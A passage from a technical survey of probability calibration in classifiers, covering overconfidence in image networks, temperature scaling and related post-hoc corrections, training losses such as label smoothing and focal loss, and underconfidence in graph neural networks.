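A convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 nevertheless followed the same pattern:

| Passes through the training data | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
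| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

Between passes 2,000 and 4,000, the network classified every training example correctly, and its error on held-out data barely changed. But its weights kept growing, and its validation loss rose by 17%. The linear theory predicts this rise whenever the maximum-margin separator misclassifies at least one validation example, because the loss on that example grows with the weights.

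Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should decide when to stop by looking at the validation error and not the validation loss. That is reasonable if only the predicted class matters, but it can ruin the scores. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, examine linear classifiers with at least as many weights as training examples and with noisy labels, so that a boundary can fit every label although no boundary is right about every new input. If gradient descent stops at a well-chosen moment, the scores approach the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. If it runs forever, the expected loss on new data becomes infinite and the calibration error stays above a fixed positive level. (Their measure compares each score with the true probability at that input, which is stricter than confidence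 calibration.)

Long training can also hurt accuracy in this setting. For one class of these problems, Wu and colleagues prove that any classifier that fits all the training labels has an avoidable error of at least a constant divided by √(ln n), where n is the number of examples. Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. The ideal stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, but a penalty on large weights has a similar effect to stopping early. At matching strengths, early stopping and the penalty give weight vectors that differ in direction by at most 45 degrees.

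### Overconfidence without memorisation

A classifier can be overconfident even if it has far too few weights to memorise its training data. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studies logistic regression, the standard linear method for two classes, in a case that should favour it. The data follow a logistic model, the features have a normal distribution, and there are many more examples (n) than weights (d). The paper proves that if n and d grow in a fixed ratio, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. The gap between confidence and accuracy is roughly proportional to d/n, so ten times as many examples per weight reduce it to about a tenth.

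The gap arises because the fitted weights are slightly wrong in both length and direction. Suppose the true weight vector has length 1, while the fitted one has length 1.1 and points 18 degrees away from it. A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a fitted logit of 2.20. Among inputs with that fitted logit, the true logit averages 2.20 × cos 18° / 1.1 = 1.90, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The predicted class is correct 86.6% of the time instead of 90%. Most of the gap comes from the lower average. The spread adds a little because the sigmoid flattens at high logits, so a logit below the average lowers the probability more than a logit equally far above the average raises it.

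In simulations with 100 weights, Bai and colleagues found overconfidence at every sample size they tried, from 400 to 10,000 examples. The multiclass version was also overconfident when they fitted it to 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes. This could have happened because real images do not follow a logistic model, so they replaced the labels with random ones drawn from a fitted logistic model, and the overconfidence got worse.

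Bai and colleagues' theorem covers only training without a penalty on large weights. They note that such a penalty usually reduces calibration error, although the strength that gives the best calibration may not give the best accuracy. If the number of weights stays fixed while the data grow, classical theory predicts overconfidence and underconfidence about equally often. Bai and colleagues also constructed an underconfident model by replacing the logistic curve with one that steepens before it flattens, but the effect was weak and appeared in simulations only for confidences between 0.50 and 0.51.

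### Depth, width and regularisation in 2017

Guo and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2017. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85%. A ResNet, a newer design with 110 layers, was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%.

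They varied parts of the design to look for the reason. Making a ResNet deeper or wider reduced its classification error but raised its ECE substantially. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to keep training stable, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, and kept improving it at strengths well beyond the one that gave the best accuracy.

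Guo and colleagues also tracked the test NLL of a 110-layer ResNet during training on CIFAR-100. Both the test error and the NLL dropped immediately after the learning rate was cut at epoch 250. The NLL then began to rise while the error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the gain in accuracy came with worse probability estimates. They attributed the effect of depth and width to logit growth, because a larger network fits the training set more completely and further reductions in the loss then come from higher confidence.

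Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", although they describe "strong effects" in their conclusion. Their experiments do not identify the mechanism, because depth, width and weight decay all change how well the network fits its training data. The bound of Carrell and colleagues suggests that all three act through the gap between training and test error. This would explain why extra weight decay kept improving calibration after accuracy had peaked, since a heavy penalty also raises the training error and can narrow the gap. Guo and colleagues' results on easy tasks also fit this explanation. On pictures of house numbers, the network had an error rate of only 1.98% and an ECE of 0.44%.

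Similar networks were still overconfident six years later. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) tested eight image classifiers with ECEs from 2.6% to 19.9%. The temperatures that minimised the held-out loss ranged from 1.07 to 2.14. Dividing the logits by a temperature is equivalent to shrinking the last layer's weights by the same factor. By this measure, the logits of the network with the highest temperature were more than twice as large as they should have been.

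### Underconfident image models

Some newer image models are systematically underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three of them, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older designs, ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer. All six classify photographs from ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the test images but had an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. The comparison contradicts a 2021 study by Minderer and colleagues, which found that accuracy and calibration improved together.

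Hekler and colleagues then tested the models under dataset shift, where the test images differ from the training images. They altered ImageNet images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog or blur, each at five levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, the older models' ECE rose and the newer models' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newly collected photographs, the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051, while the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037.

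The improvement occurred because the initial underconfidence offset the effect of distribution shift. Shift generally lowers accuracy more than confidence, which worsens calibration in an overconfident model but can improve it in an underconfident one. For example, a model with 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence might drop to 76% and 73%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 3, even though the model makes many more mistakes.

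The pattern did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the designs, starting from the ImageNet weights, on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, the ECE rose along with the error for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the stability on ImageNet came from how the models were trained, particularly pretraining on vast amounts of similar data, and not from the architecture.

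The study lists possible causes of the underconfidence: architecture, the scale and variety of the pretraining data, strong augmentation (randomly distorting the training images) and other regularisation. It does not compare models trained with and without each factor, so it cannot separate their effects. Pretraining on a larger image collection does not explain the underconfidence on its own, because the Vision Transformer in the comparison was also pretrained this way.

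### What pretraining changes under dataset shift

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) varied the training in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that occur in practice, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples with a different stain, or wildlife photographs from new locations. Some models started from random weights, while others were fine-tuned from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which are large networks already trained on huge image collections.

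The fine-tuned models were substantially better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data, with every calibration method tested. After comparing models of different sizes, Roschewitz and colleagues attributed the advantage to pretraining rather than the number of weights. Hekler and colleagues also found pretraining valuable, but here the benefit extended to medical tasks. The two studies made different comparisons, however, because all of Hekler and colleagues' medical models were pretrained.

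The study also tested changes to the loss that limit confidence. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number and divides the remainder equally among all classes. Entropy regularisation adds a term to the loss that favours more evenly spread scores. Neither was consistently effective alone. Before any post-training correction, models trained from scratch with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of those seven, their ECE was half that of models trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

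Calibration often got worse on familiar data. For fine-tuned models, the combination gave the best calibration under shift on six tasks, but on three of those it worsened calibration on familiar images. Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off among corrections applied after training. The trade-off is hard to avoid with any method that lowers confidence everywhere, because confidence low enough for the shifted images is too low for the familiar ones.

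### Which way the error goes

In the two-class calculation, confidence equals accuracy on the training data, so the classifier is overconfident if it does worse on new inputs than in training and underconfident if it does better. Networks usually do better on examples they have trained on, which explains the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues saw. With strong augmentation, a network can instead do better on new inputs. If it gets 80% of its distorted training images right and learns to be 80% confident, but gets 86% of clean test images right, it will be underconfident by 6 percentage points on the test images.

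Label smoothing lowers confidence even when training and test images are equally hard. If it spreads a tenth of each label's weight evenly over all classes, the best score for a class with true probability p is 0.9p plus 0.1 divided by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, this would lower an average confidence of 0.862, equal to ConvNeXt's accuracy, to 0.776. The gap of 0.086 is close to the ECE of 0.094 that Hekler and colleagues measured, but they do not mention label smoothing as a cause, and the similarity could be a coincidence.

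Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident also depends on the test data. A model that is underconfident by 9 points on familiar images becomes overconfident if its accuracy falls more than 9 points further than its confidence. Under the most severe shifts in Hekler and colleagues' tests, some of the newer models became slightly overconfident, while ConvNeXt remained underconfident.

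## Correcting scores with temperature scaling and other methods

Post-hoc calibration can often correct a classifier's scores without retraining it. Developers fit a small adjustment to labelled data held back from training. The most widely used method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2017.

### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling has four steps:

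1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on the held-out data and save the logits.
3. Find the positive number T that gives the lowest average NLL on this data when all the logits are divided by T before the softmax.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by the same T.

Dividing by T keeps the logits in the same order, so accuracy stays exactly the same.

Suppose ten held-out inputs all have the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the running example. The true class has logit 4 for seven of the inputs, logit 2 for two, and logit 1 for the remaining one.

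| T | Scores | Average NLL | Average logit, weighted by the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.870 | 3.65 |
| 1.56 | 0.702, 0.195, 0.103 | 0.802 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 | 0.814 | 3.12 |

The last column shows how a program can find the best T. The slope of the loss is zero when the weighted average equals the average logit of the true class, which is 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.3. The weighted average falls steadily as T rises, so a simple search can find the only solution. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. The confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.702, which is close to the accuracy of 70% but not exact, because a single T has to fit all three scores.

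The search for T has no solution if the classifier is right on every held-out input, because the loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) avoid this by smoothing the data slightly. They also found that the code Guo and colleagues published did not always converge to the best T. In 1,365 tests on tabular data, that code raised the average NLL by 0.028, while their own version lowered it by 0.015. The code now has a fix, but older comparisons that used it may have made temperature scaling look worse than it is.

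Clarté and colleagues use a different rule, expectation consistency, which adjusts T until the average confidence on the held-out data equals the accuracy. In the example, this gives 1.57 instead of 1.56. The two rules also gave similar temperatures for their eight image classifiers. The ECE with expectation consistency was never higher than with NLL fitting, and it was lower by at most half a percentage point. On the worst-calibrated network, NLL fitting reduced the ECE from 19.9% to 5.3%, and expectation consistency reduced it to 4.8%. Because expectation consistency matches only the overall averages, overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

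### More flexible corrections

A temperature treats all classes alike. Other methods fit more numbers, and most of them can change the predicted class. In this table z stands for the logits, p for the scores and K for the number of classes:

| Method | Corrected scores | Fitted numbers | Keeps the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, expectation consistency | softmax(z / T) | 1 | Yes |
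| Platt scaling (two classes) | sigmoid(az + b) | 2 | Not if b moves the threshold |
| Vector scaling | softmax(vz + b), with one v and one b per class | 2K | Not always |
| Matrix scaling | softmax(Wz + b), with W a full matrix | K² + K | Not always |
| Dirichlet calibration | softmax(W ln p + b) | K² + K | Not always |
| Histogram binning | Observed frequency in the score's bin | One per bin and class | Not always |
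| Isotonic regression | Non-decreasing step function of the score | Depends on the data | Only if all classes share one function |

**Platt scaling** replaces a single logit z, the difference between the two classes' logits, with az + b. The factor a acts as 1/T, and the offset b corrects a general bias towards one class. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a logit of −0.3 becomes +0.2, which changes the predicted class. Berta and colleagues show that if z has a normal distribution within each class, with the same spread in both, the exact correction has Platt's form. If the spreads differ, it also needs a term in z². Adding that term in 2,184 two-class tests increased the average reduction in NLL from 0.015 to 0.018.

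**Vector scaling** gives every class its own factor and offset. **Matrix scaling** makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones, so it can correct, for example, a tendency to mistake dogs for cats.

**Dirichlet calibration** has the same form as matrix scaling but uses the logarithms of the scores as input. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) derives it by assuming that the score vectors within each class follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over vectors whose entries add up to 1. It needs no logits, so it also works for classifiers such as decision trees. Across 231 combinations of dataset and classifier, most of them without neural networks, it had the best average rank for NLL among six correction methods.

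**Histogram binning** sorts the scores for one class into bins and replaces each score with the share of held-out inputs in its bin that belong to the class. Doing this separately for every class can change how the classes rank. An input might score 0.48 for "cat" and 0.44 for "dog", but if the shares for those bins are 0.40 and 0.45, the prediction becomes "dog".

**Isotonic regression** chooses the steps from the data and requires only that the corrected score never falls as the original one rises. If four predictions with confidences 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 turn out right, wrong, right and right, the first two are out of order, so the method averages them and returns 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A later mistake at confidence 0.9 would have an infinite NLL. In Berta and colleagues' two-class tests, isotonic regression improved the average Brier score by 0.0025 but worsened the average NLL by 0.091.

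### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues tested these methods, apart from Dirichlet calibration and expectation consistency, on 19 combinations of network and dataset. Five of them show the main patterns. The figures are ECE in percent, with 15 bins:

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
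| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 9.19 | 1.85 | 3.0 | 21.13 | 4.34 | 5.22 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | Did not converge | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| Averaging network, news articles in 20 categories | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 5.52 |

Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was a set of news stories on which the ECE was already below 1%. Guo and colleagues write that temperature scaling beat all the other methods on images, which slightly overstates their results, since it had the lowest ECE for ten of the 15 image classifiers. It didn't have the lowest ECE for any of the four text classifiers. Many of the differences on CIFAR-10 are only a few tenths of a percentage point, too small to rank the methods reliably on 10,000 test images. The large differences on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet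 are more informative.

Some of the methods reduced accuracy, which ECE does not show. Matrix scaling raised the ResNet-110's error rate on CIFAR-100 from 27.8% to 38.8%. Histogram binning raised the ResNet-152's error rate on ImageNet from 22.3% to 48.1%. The 25,000 held-out ImageNet images include only about 25 of each class, so the frequencies in many bins are estimated from very few examples.

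### Why matrix scaling failed, and how to fix it

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so with unlimited data it could not do worse on NLL. But with 100 classes it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out images to fit them. With ten classes it has 110 parameters, and on CIFAR-10 it worked about as well as the other methods. Vector scaling learned nearly the same factor for every class, which suggests that most of the miscalibration came from the overall scale of the logits.

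Matrix scaling is itself a linear classifier with the logits as its inputs, and it can overfit the held-out images. This failure resembles the overconfidence that the correction should remove.

Guo and colleagues concluded that any correction with tens of thousands of parameters would overfit a small held-out set, even with regularisation. Kull and colleagues challenged this two years later. They penalised the offsets and the off-diagonal entries of W, which mix the classes, and set each penalty's strength by cross-validation. On 14 networks, matrix scaling with these penalties had the best average rank for NLL, ahead of temperature scaling.

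Berta and colleagues developed the idea into structured matrix scaling. They first fit a temperature, then allow the matrix to depart from that solution, with separate penalties for the diagonal, the off-diagonal entries and the offsets. The penalties are stronger for groups with more numbers and weaker when there is more held-out data. With little data the result therefore stays close to temperature scaling. These are the changes in test NLL on CIFAR-100, where negative numbers are improvements:

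| Network | Temperature | Matrix, no penalty | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | −0.134 | +8.204 | −0.273 |
| ResNet-110 | −0.602 | +35.361 | −0.608 |
| DenseNet-40 | −0.961 | +28.982 | −0.970 |

Regularisation solves the overfitting, but the extra flexibility often helps little. The temperature alone accounts for 99% of the improvement for the ResNet and about half for LeNet. The benefit was clearer on tabular data, where structured matrix scaling lowered the average NLL by 0.021, compared with 0.015 for temperature scaling, and beat every other method by a statistically significant amount. Berta and colleagues had used about half of the 65 datasets to look for good default penalties, which may favour their method somewhat. A full matrix for ImageNet would need more than a million parameters, so they tested only the vector version there. It lowered the ResNet-152's NLL by 0.049,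 compared with 0.047 for temperature scaling.

### Label smoothing

Some methods change the training instead, so that the raw scores are better from the start. In label smoothing with strength α, the target is 1 − α + α/K for the true class and α/K for every other class. The loss is then lowest at a finite logit margin,

ln(1 + K(1 − α)/α),

which is 3.3 for three classes and α = 0.1. Going beyond it raises the loss.

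The same formula applies to every wrong class, so label smoothing also pushes the wrong logits towards equality. In the running example, the logits 2 and 1 indicate that the second class is a more plausible alternative than the third, and smoothing tends to erase this difference on the training examples. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found evidence of this loss of information when they trained small networks to match the scores of larger "teacher" networks on handwritten digits. Although the teacher trained with label smoothing was more accurate than the ordinary one, the small network trained to match it had an error rate of 0.91%, compared with 0.74% for the one trained to match the ordinary teacher.

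Label smoothing and temperature scaling can substitute for each other. Müller and colleagues' ResNet-56 had an ECE of 15.0% on CIFAR-100. A temperature of 1.9 reduced it to 2.1%, and retraining with label smoothing (α = 0.05) reduced it to 2.4%. Using both does not always help, since changing the temperature of a translation model trained with label smoothing made its calibration worse.

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, compared several training methods before and after fitting a temperature. The table shows the ECE, in percent, of a ResNet-50 trained with each method. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and focal loss, in the last row, is another change to the training loss.

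| Training loss | CIFAR-10, before | After | CIFAR-100, before | After | Tiny-ImageNet, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 | 0.64 | 5.90 | 1.61 | 5.75 | 1.98 |
| Label smoothing | 3.98 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 2.52 | 4.63 | 2.46 |
| Focal loss | 1.14 | 0.91 | 2.73 | 2.08 | 3.12 | 2.26 |

After temperature scaling, ordinary cross-entropy has the lowest ECE of the three training methods on every dataset. The temperature is fitted to minimise NLL, not ECE, and on CIFAR-100 scaling raised the ECE of the network trained with label smoothing from 1.39% to 2.52%. Label smoothing also had a higher NLL than cross-entropy after scaling in all five of the study's image tests. On a set of newsgroup posts, however, label smoothing raised accuracy from 77% to 83% and still had the lower NLL after scaling.

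### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the true class's score p rises:

−(1 − p)^γ ln p.

With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.9. Once the network classifies an example correctly with fairly high confidence, larger logits barely reduce the loss, so their growth slows. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning* (2022) describes the effect as an implicit reward for evenly spread scores, with γ setting its strength. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), which proposed the loss for this purpose, reports better calibration than with cross-entropy, with or without label smoothing.

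However, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If one of two classes has a true probability of 0.9, average cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.9, but average focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at 0.69. This bias can offset the overconfidence of a network that has nearly memorised its training set, but if the network has little overconfidence, the scores end up too low. This probably explains Horowitz and Gal's results on two tabular datasets, where focal loss gave ECEs of about 14% and cross-entropy gave less than 2%. Fitting a temperature reduced the focal-loss ECEs to 5.6% and 2.9%.

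In the largest study of combining training losses with post-hoc correction, Roschewitz and colleagues tested five losses, including label smoothing and focal loss, each with ten correction methods on eight image tasks. After correction, none of the other losses consistently beat cross-entropy. The researchers conclude that developers who correct scores after training don't need a special loss.

A training method can still help after temperature scaling if it improves more than the overall scale of the logits. Horowitz and Gal propose a penalty for giving different scores to training examples that the network represents similarly. On CIFAR-100, their ResNet-50 had almost the same ECE after a temperature fit as one trained with cross-entropy (1.63% against 1.61%). But its accuracy was about two points higher, and its NLL was 0.794 compared with 0.849. Most of that gain must come from scores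 that separate the cases better.

### Mixup

Mixup changes the training data rather than the loss. It blends two randomly chosen images and their labels in the same proportion. For a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog, the targets are 0.7 and 0.3, and the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Larger margins on this blended image raise the loss, which discourages overconfidence.

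Mixup's averaged label can be wrong for the blended image. People shown a cat with a faint dog overlaid would not call it a dog 30% of the time. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) notes that recent work has identified this simple averaging as a limitation, and describes variants that use mixup only as an additional training term or that constrain how the confidences on blended and original images compare. Like other strong augmentation, mixup can also leave a network underconfident, in which case fitting a temperature afterwards would give a T below 1.

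### Groups and shifts that a single temperature cannot fit

Suppose a two-class classifier gives every image a logit margin of 4 and is right on 90% of images taken by day and 70% of those taken at night. The temperature that calibrates its scores is 1.82 for the daytime images and 4.72 for the night images. If the held-out data contain equal numbers of each, the fitted T is 2.89 and every image gets a confidence of 0.80. The ECE on the mixture is zero, but the classifier is underconfident by 10 points during the day and overconfident by 10 points at night.

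The hidden error appears in the ECE when the mixture changes. If the developer uses the classifier only at night, all its predictions are overconfident by 10 points. If the held-out images had all come from daytime, these predictions would be overconfident by 20 points. Matrix scaling would not help, because the logits are the same in both groups. The correction has to use other information, such as the time of day or the network's internal representation of the image.

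When the groups are classes, the logits may contain enough information to correct each group's scores. Kull and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The top-class scores then passed a statistical test of calibration at the 1% level, but the scores for one class were still too high and those for another too low, and a test that checked each class separately rejected calibration (p < 0.0001). Dirichlet calibration, which can treat each class differently, narrowly passed this class-by-class test at the 1% level.

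Temperature scaling can use more information by giving each input its own temperature, as some methods for graphs do for each node. For images, Density-Aware Calibration adjusts the temperature according to how far the network's representation of an input lies from those of familiar examples. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this method helped substantially on mammograms from a different scanner, made some corrections worse on tissue samples with a different stain, and had little effect on many of the other tasks.

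A simpler remedy worked more consistently. Before fitting the correction, they added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out data. A set about a tenth the size of the held-out data was usually a good compromise. Adding the photographs improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, whichever training loss they had used, probably because unfamiliar images lead to a higher temperature. Temperature scaling with the added images did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data. As with other methods that lower confidence, calibration on familiar images sometimes became substantially worse.

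### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the softmax scores of separately trained networks, leaving each network's logits unchanged. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, and it tends to be lower where they disagree. If two networks give "cat" a score of 0.9 and a third gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, the ensemble predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.73, while the average confidence of the three networks is 0.80.

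Averaging the predictions of several networks usually raises accuracy, so an ensemble of calibrated networks will tend to be underconfident on familiar data. Earlier studies disagreed on whether ensembles are better calibrated than single networks. Roschewitz and colleagues tested ensembles of three networks and found that they were better calibrated than single networks under distribution shift with every correction method.

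The better order for the two steps depends on the data. Fitting a temperature to the finished ensemble generally gave better calibration on familiar data, because it can correct the underconfidence, but on shifted data, where lower confidence helps, it was better to fit one to each member before averaging. Adding the texture images, which had helped single networks, often made ensembles worse on both kinds of data. For shifted data, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend fine-tuning several foundation models, fitting an ordinary temperature to each, and then averaging their scores.

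## Calibration of graph neural networks

In 2019, Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro applied corrections designed for ordinary classifiers to GNNs. These corrections treat every node alike, and they failed to calibrate the scores on some of the harder tasks. In 2021, Wang and co-authors found that GNNs tend to be underconfident. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022) review both results in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* and investigate which nodes have unreliable scores.

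### Underconfidence on real graphs

Hsu and colleagues trained two kinds of GNN. The graph convolutional network (GCN) gives a node's neighbours fixed weights, while the graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight each neighbour gets. Four of their graphs connect papers through citations (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and CoraFull), two connect Amazon products that customers buy together (Computers and Photo), and two connect co-authors (CS and Physics). Labels were known for 15% of the nodes. This table shows the ECE on the other nodes before any correction, in percent, calculated with 15 bins and averaged over 75 runs. Homophily here is the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its class, averaged over all nodes.

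| Graph | Nodes | Homophily | ECE, GCN | ECE, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 83% | 13.04 | 23.31 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 71% | 10.66 | 22.88 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 79% | 7.18 | 12.32 |
| CoraFull | 19,793 | 59% | 6.50 | 4.73 |
| Computers | 13,752 | 79% | 3.00 | 1.88 |
| Photo | 7,650 | 84% | 2.24 | 2.02 |
| CS | 18,333 | 83% | 1.65 | 1.40 |
| Physics | 34,493 | 92% | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Hsu and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for all of these graphs except CoraFull. The GNNs were generally underconfident, much more so on some graphs than on others, but on Physics they were well calibrated, with no significant bias in either direction. Physics also has the highest homophily, but homophily cannot fully explain the differences in calibration, because the GCN's ECE was about eight times higher on Cora than on CS, which has almost the same homophily.

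### The five factors

Hsu and colleagues list general underconfidence as the first of five factors that influence calibration. The others concern differences between nodes:

- **Varied predictions.** Some nodes get nearly all their score on one class and others get evenly spread scores. This variation was greater than for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which suggests that one correction may not suit every node.
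- **Distance to training nodes.** Training nodes and their direct neighbours tended to be better calibrated than nodes further away.
- **Relative confidence.** This is a node's confidence minus the average confidence of its neighbours. A node with confidence 0.6 whose neighbours average 0.85 has a relative confidence of −0.25. Nodes that were less confident than their neighbours tended to be worse calibrated.
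- **Agreement with neighbours.** If a node's predicted class matches that of n₁ neighbours and differs from that of n₂, the measure is ln((n₁ + 1)/(n₂ + 1)). It is 1.6 for nine matches and one mismatch, and 0 for an even split. Calibration error was much lower where neighbours strongly agreed.

The evidence for the last three factors is limited by how Hsu and colleagues measured each node's calibration error. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so they gave each node the error of its confidence bin. If predictions with confidence around 0.6 are right 80% of the time, every node in that bin gets an error of 0.2, wherever it is in the graph. The results therefore show where nodes with badly calibrated confidence levels are, but not whether position affects calibration among equally confident nodes.

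In *HoTS*, Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026) sorted nodes into five groups by confidence and compared the accuracy of nodes with high and low local homophily within each group. Local homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its class. On most of 18 datasets, nodes with high local homophily were more accurate at the same confidence, although results were mixed on graphs where connected nodes often differ in class. After the researchers controlled for confidence and number of neighbours, local homophily had a correlation of 0.38 with being correct. Three other properties of a node's position, including its PageRank, had correlations between −0.03 and 0.04.

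A deployed classifier can't compute a node's local homophily directly, because that requires knowing the node's true class. Any practical correction has to estimate the homophily instead.

### Weight decay in the final layer

The five factors describe where the errors occur but don't identify a mechanism. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the underconfidence to weight decay in the layer that produces the logits. In each training step, weight decay multiplies this layer's weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. This shrinks the logits by the same factor, which has the same effect as dividing them by a temperature of 1/(1 − ηλ), slightly above 1.

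A single step has a tiny effect. With the settings that Tae and colleagues use for Cora (η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0005), 200 steps would shrink the logits by only 0.1%. They also train with Adam, which rescales the gradients, so the formula does not describe their training exactly.

The point at which the weights settle is more informative. Huang and colleagues show that each training node pulls the weights of its class towards its own representation with a strength of 1 minus its score. This pull fades as the score approaches 1, while weight decay keeps pulling the weights towards zero. A simple case shows the result. Suppose there are two classes, every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, and a single weight w is also the logit margin. Training then minimises

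ln(1 + e^(−w)) + λw²/2.

With λ = 0.05, the minimum is at w = 2.1, where the confidence is 0.89 even though the classifier is always right. With λ = 0.005, the minimum is at w = 3.9 and the confidence is 0.98.

Huang and colleagues therefore reduce weight decay in the final layer only. On Cora, changing it in every layer improved calibration much less and lowered accuracy. Their method, SCAR, has a second step after training, which moves each test node's representation towards the weight vector of its predicted class to raise its confidence. This step moves nodes further if they are not adjacent to a training node. With 20 labelled nodes per class, SCAR reduced a GCN's ECE on Cora from 13.5% to 3.4%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 4.9%. In an ablation, either step alone gave an ECE about a quarter lower than temperature scaling.

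Small GNNs stop well short of memorising their training data, which is a likely reason why GNNs tend to be underconfident while image classifiers tend to be overconfident. For Cora, Tae and colleagues use two layers with 16 hidden units, train for at most 200 passes, and use dropout, which randomly switches off half of the units in training but none at test time. Dropout can make the training nodes harder to classify than the test nodes, and a network that does better in testing than in training tends to be underconfident. Huang and colleagues do not test this explanation. Weight decay does not explain the difference, because developers use it for both kinds of network, and Guo and colleagues found that more of it improved the calibration of overconfident image networks.

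The number of labels also affects calibration, but not always in the same direction. As labels per class increased from 20 to 40 to 60, the uncorrected GCN's ECE on Cora fell from 13.5% to 11.3% to 9.4%. On CoraFull, which has 70 classes, it rose from 19.9% to 23.4%.

### What happens when homophily changes

Developers may train a GNN on one graph and use it on another, or the original graph may change over time. In July 2026, Bahi derived an exact formula for how this affects calibration in the simple two-class model from the first section, with typical features +r and −r and homophily h. Both classes are equally common, every node has d neighbours, and the features have normally distributed noise with variance v. The GNN multiplies the average of a node's neighbours' features by a fixed number a to get the logit margin.

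For nodes in the first class, the average varies around a mean of (2h − 1)r with a variance of

(4h(1 − h)r² + v)/d.

With many neighbours, the average of their features is approximately normally distributed, so the logit margin is too, with variance s² and mean m for the first class and −m for the second. The variance comes partly from chance differences in how many neighbours share the node's class and partly from noise in their features.

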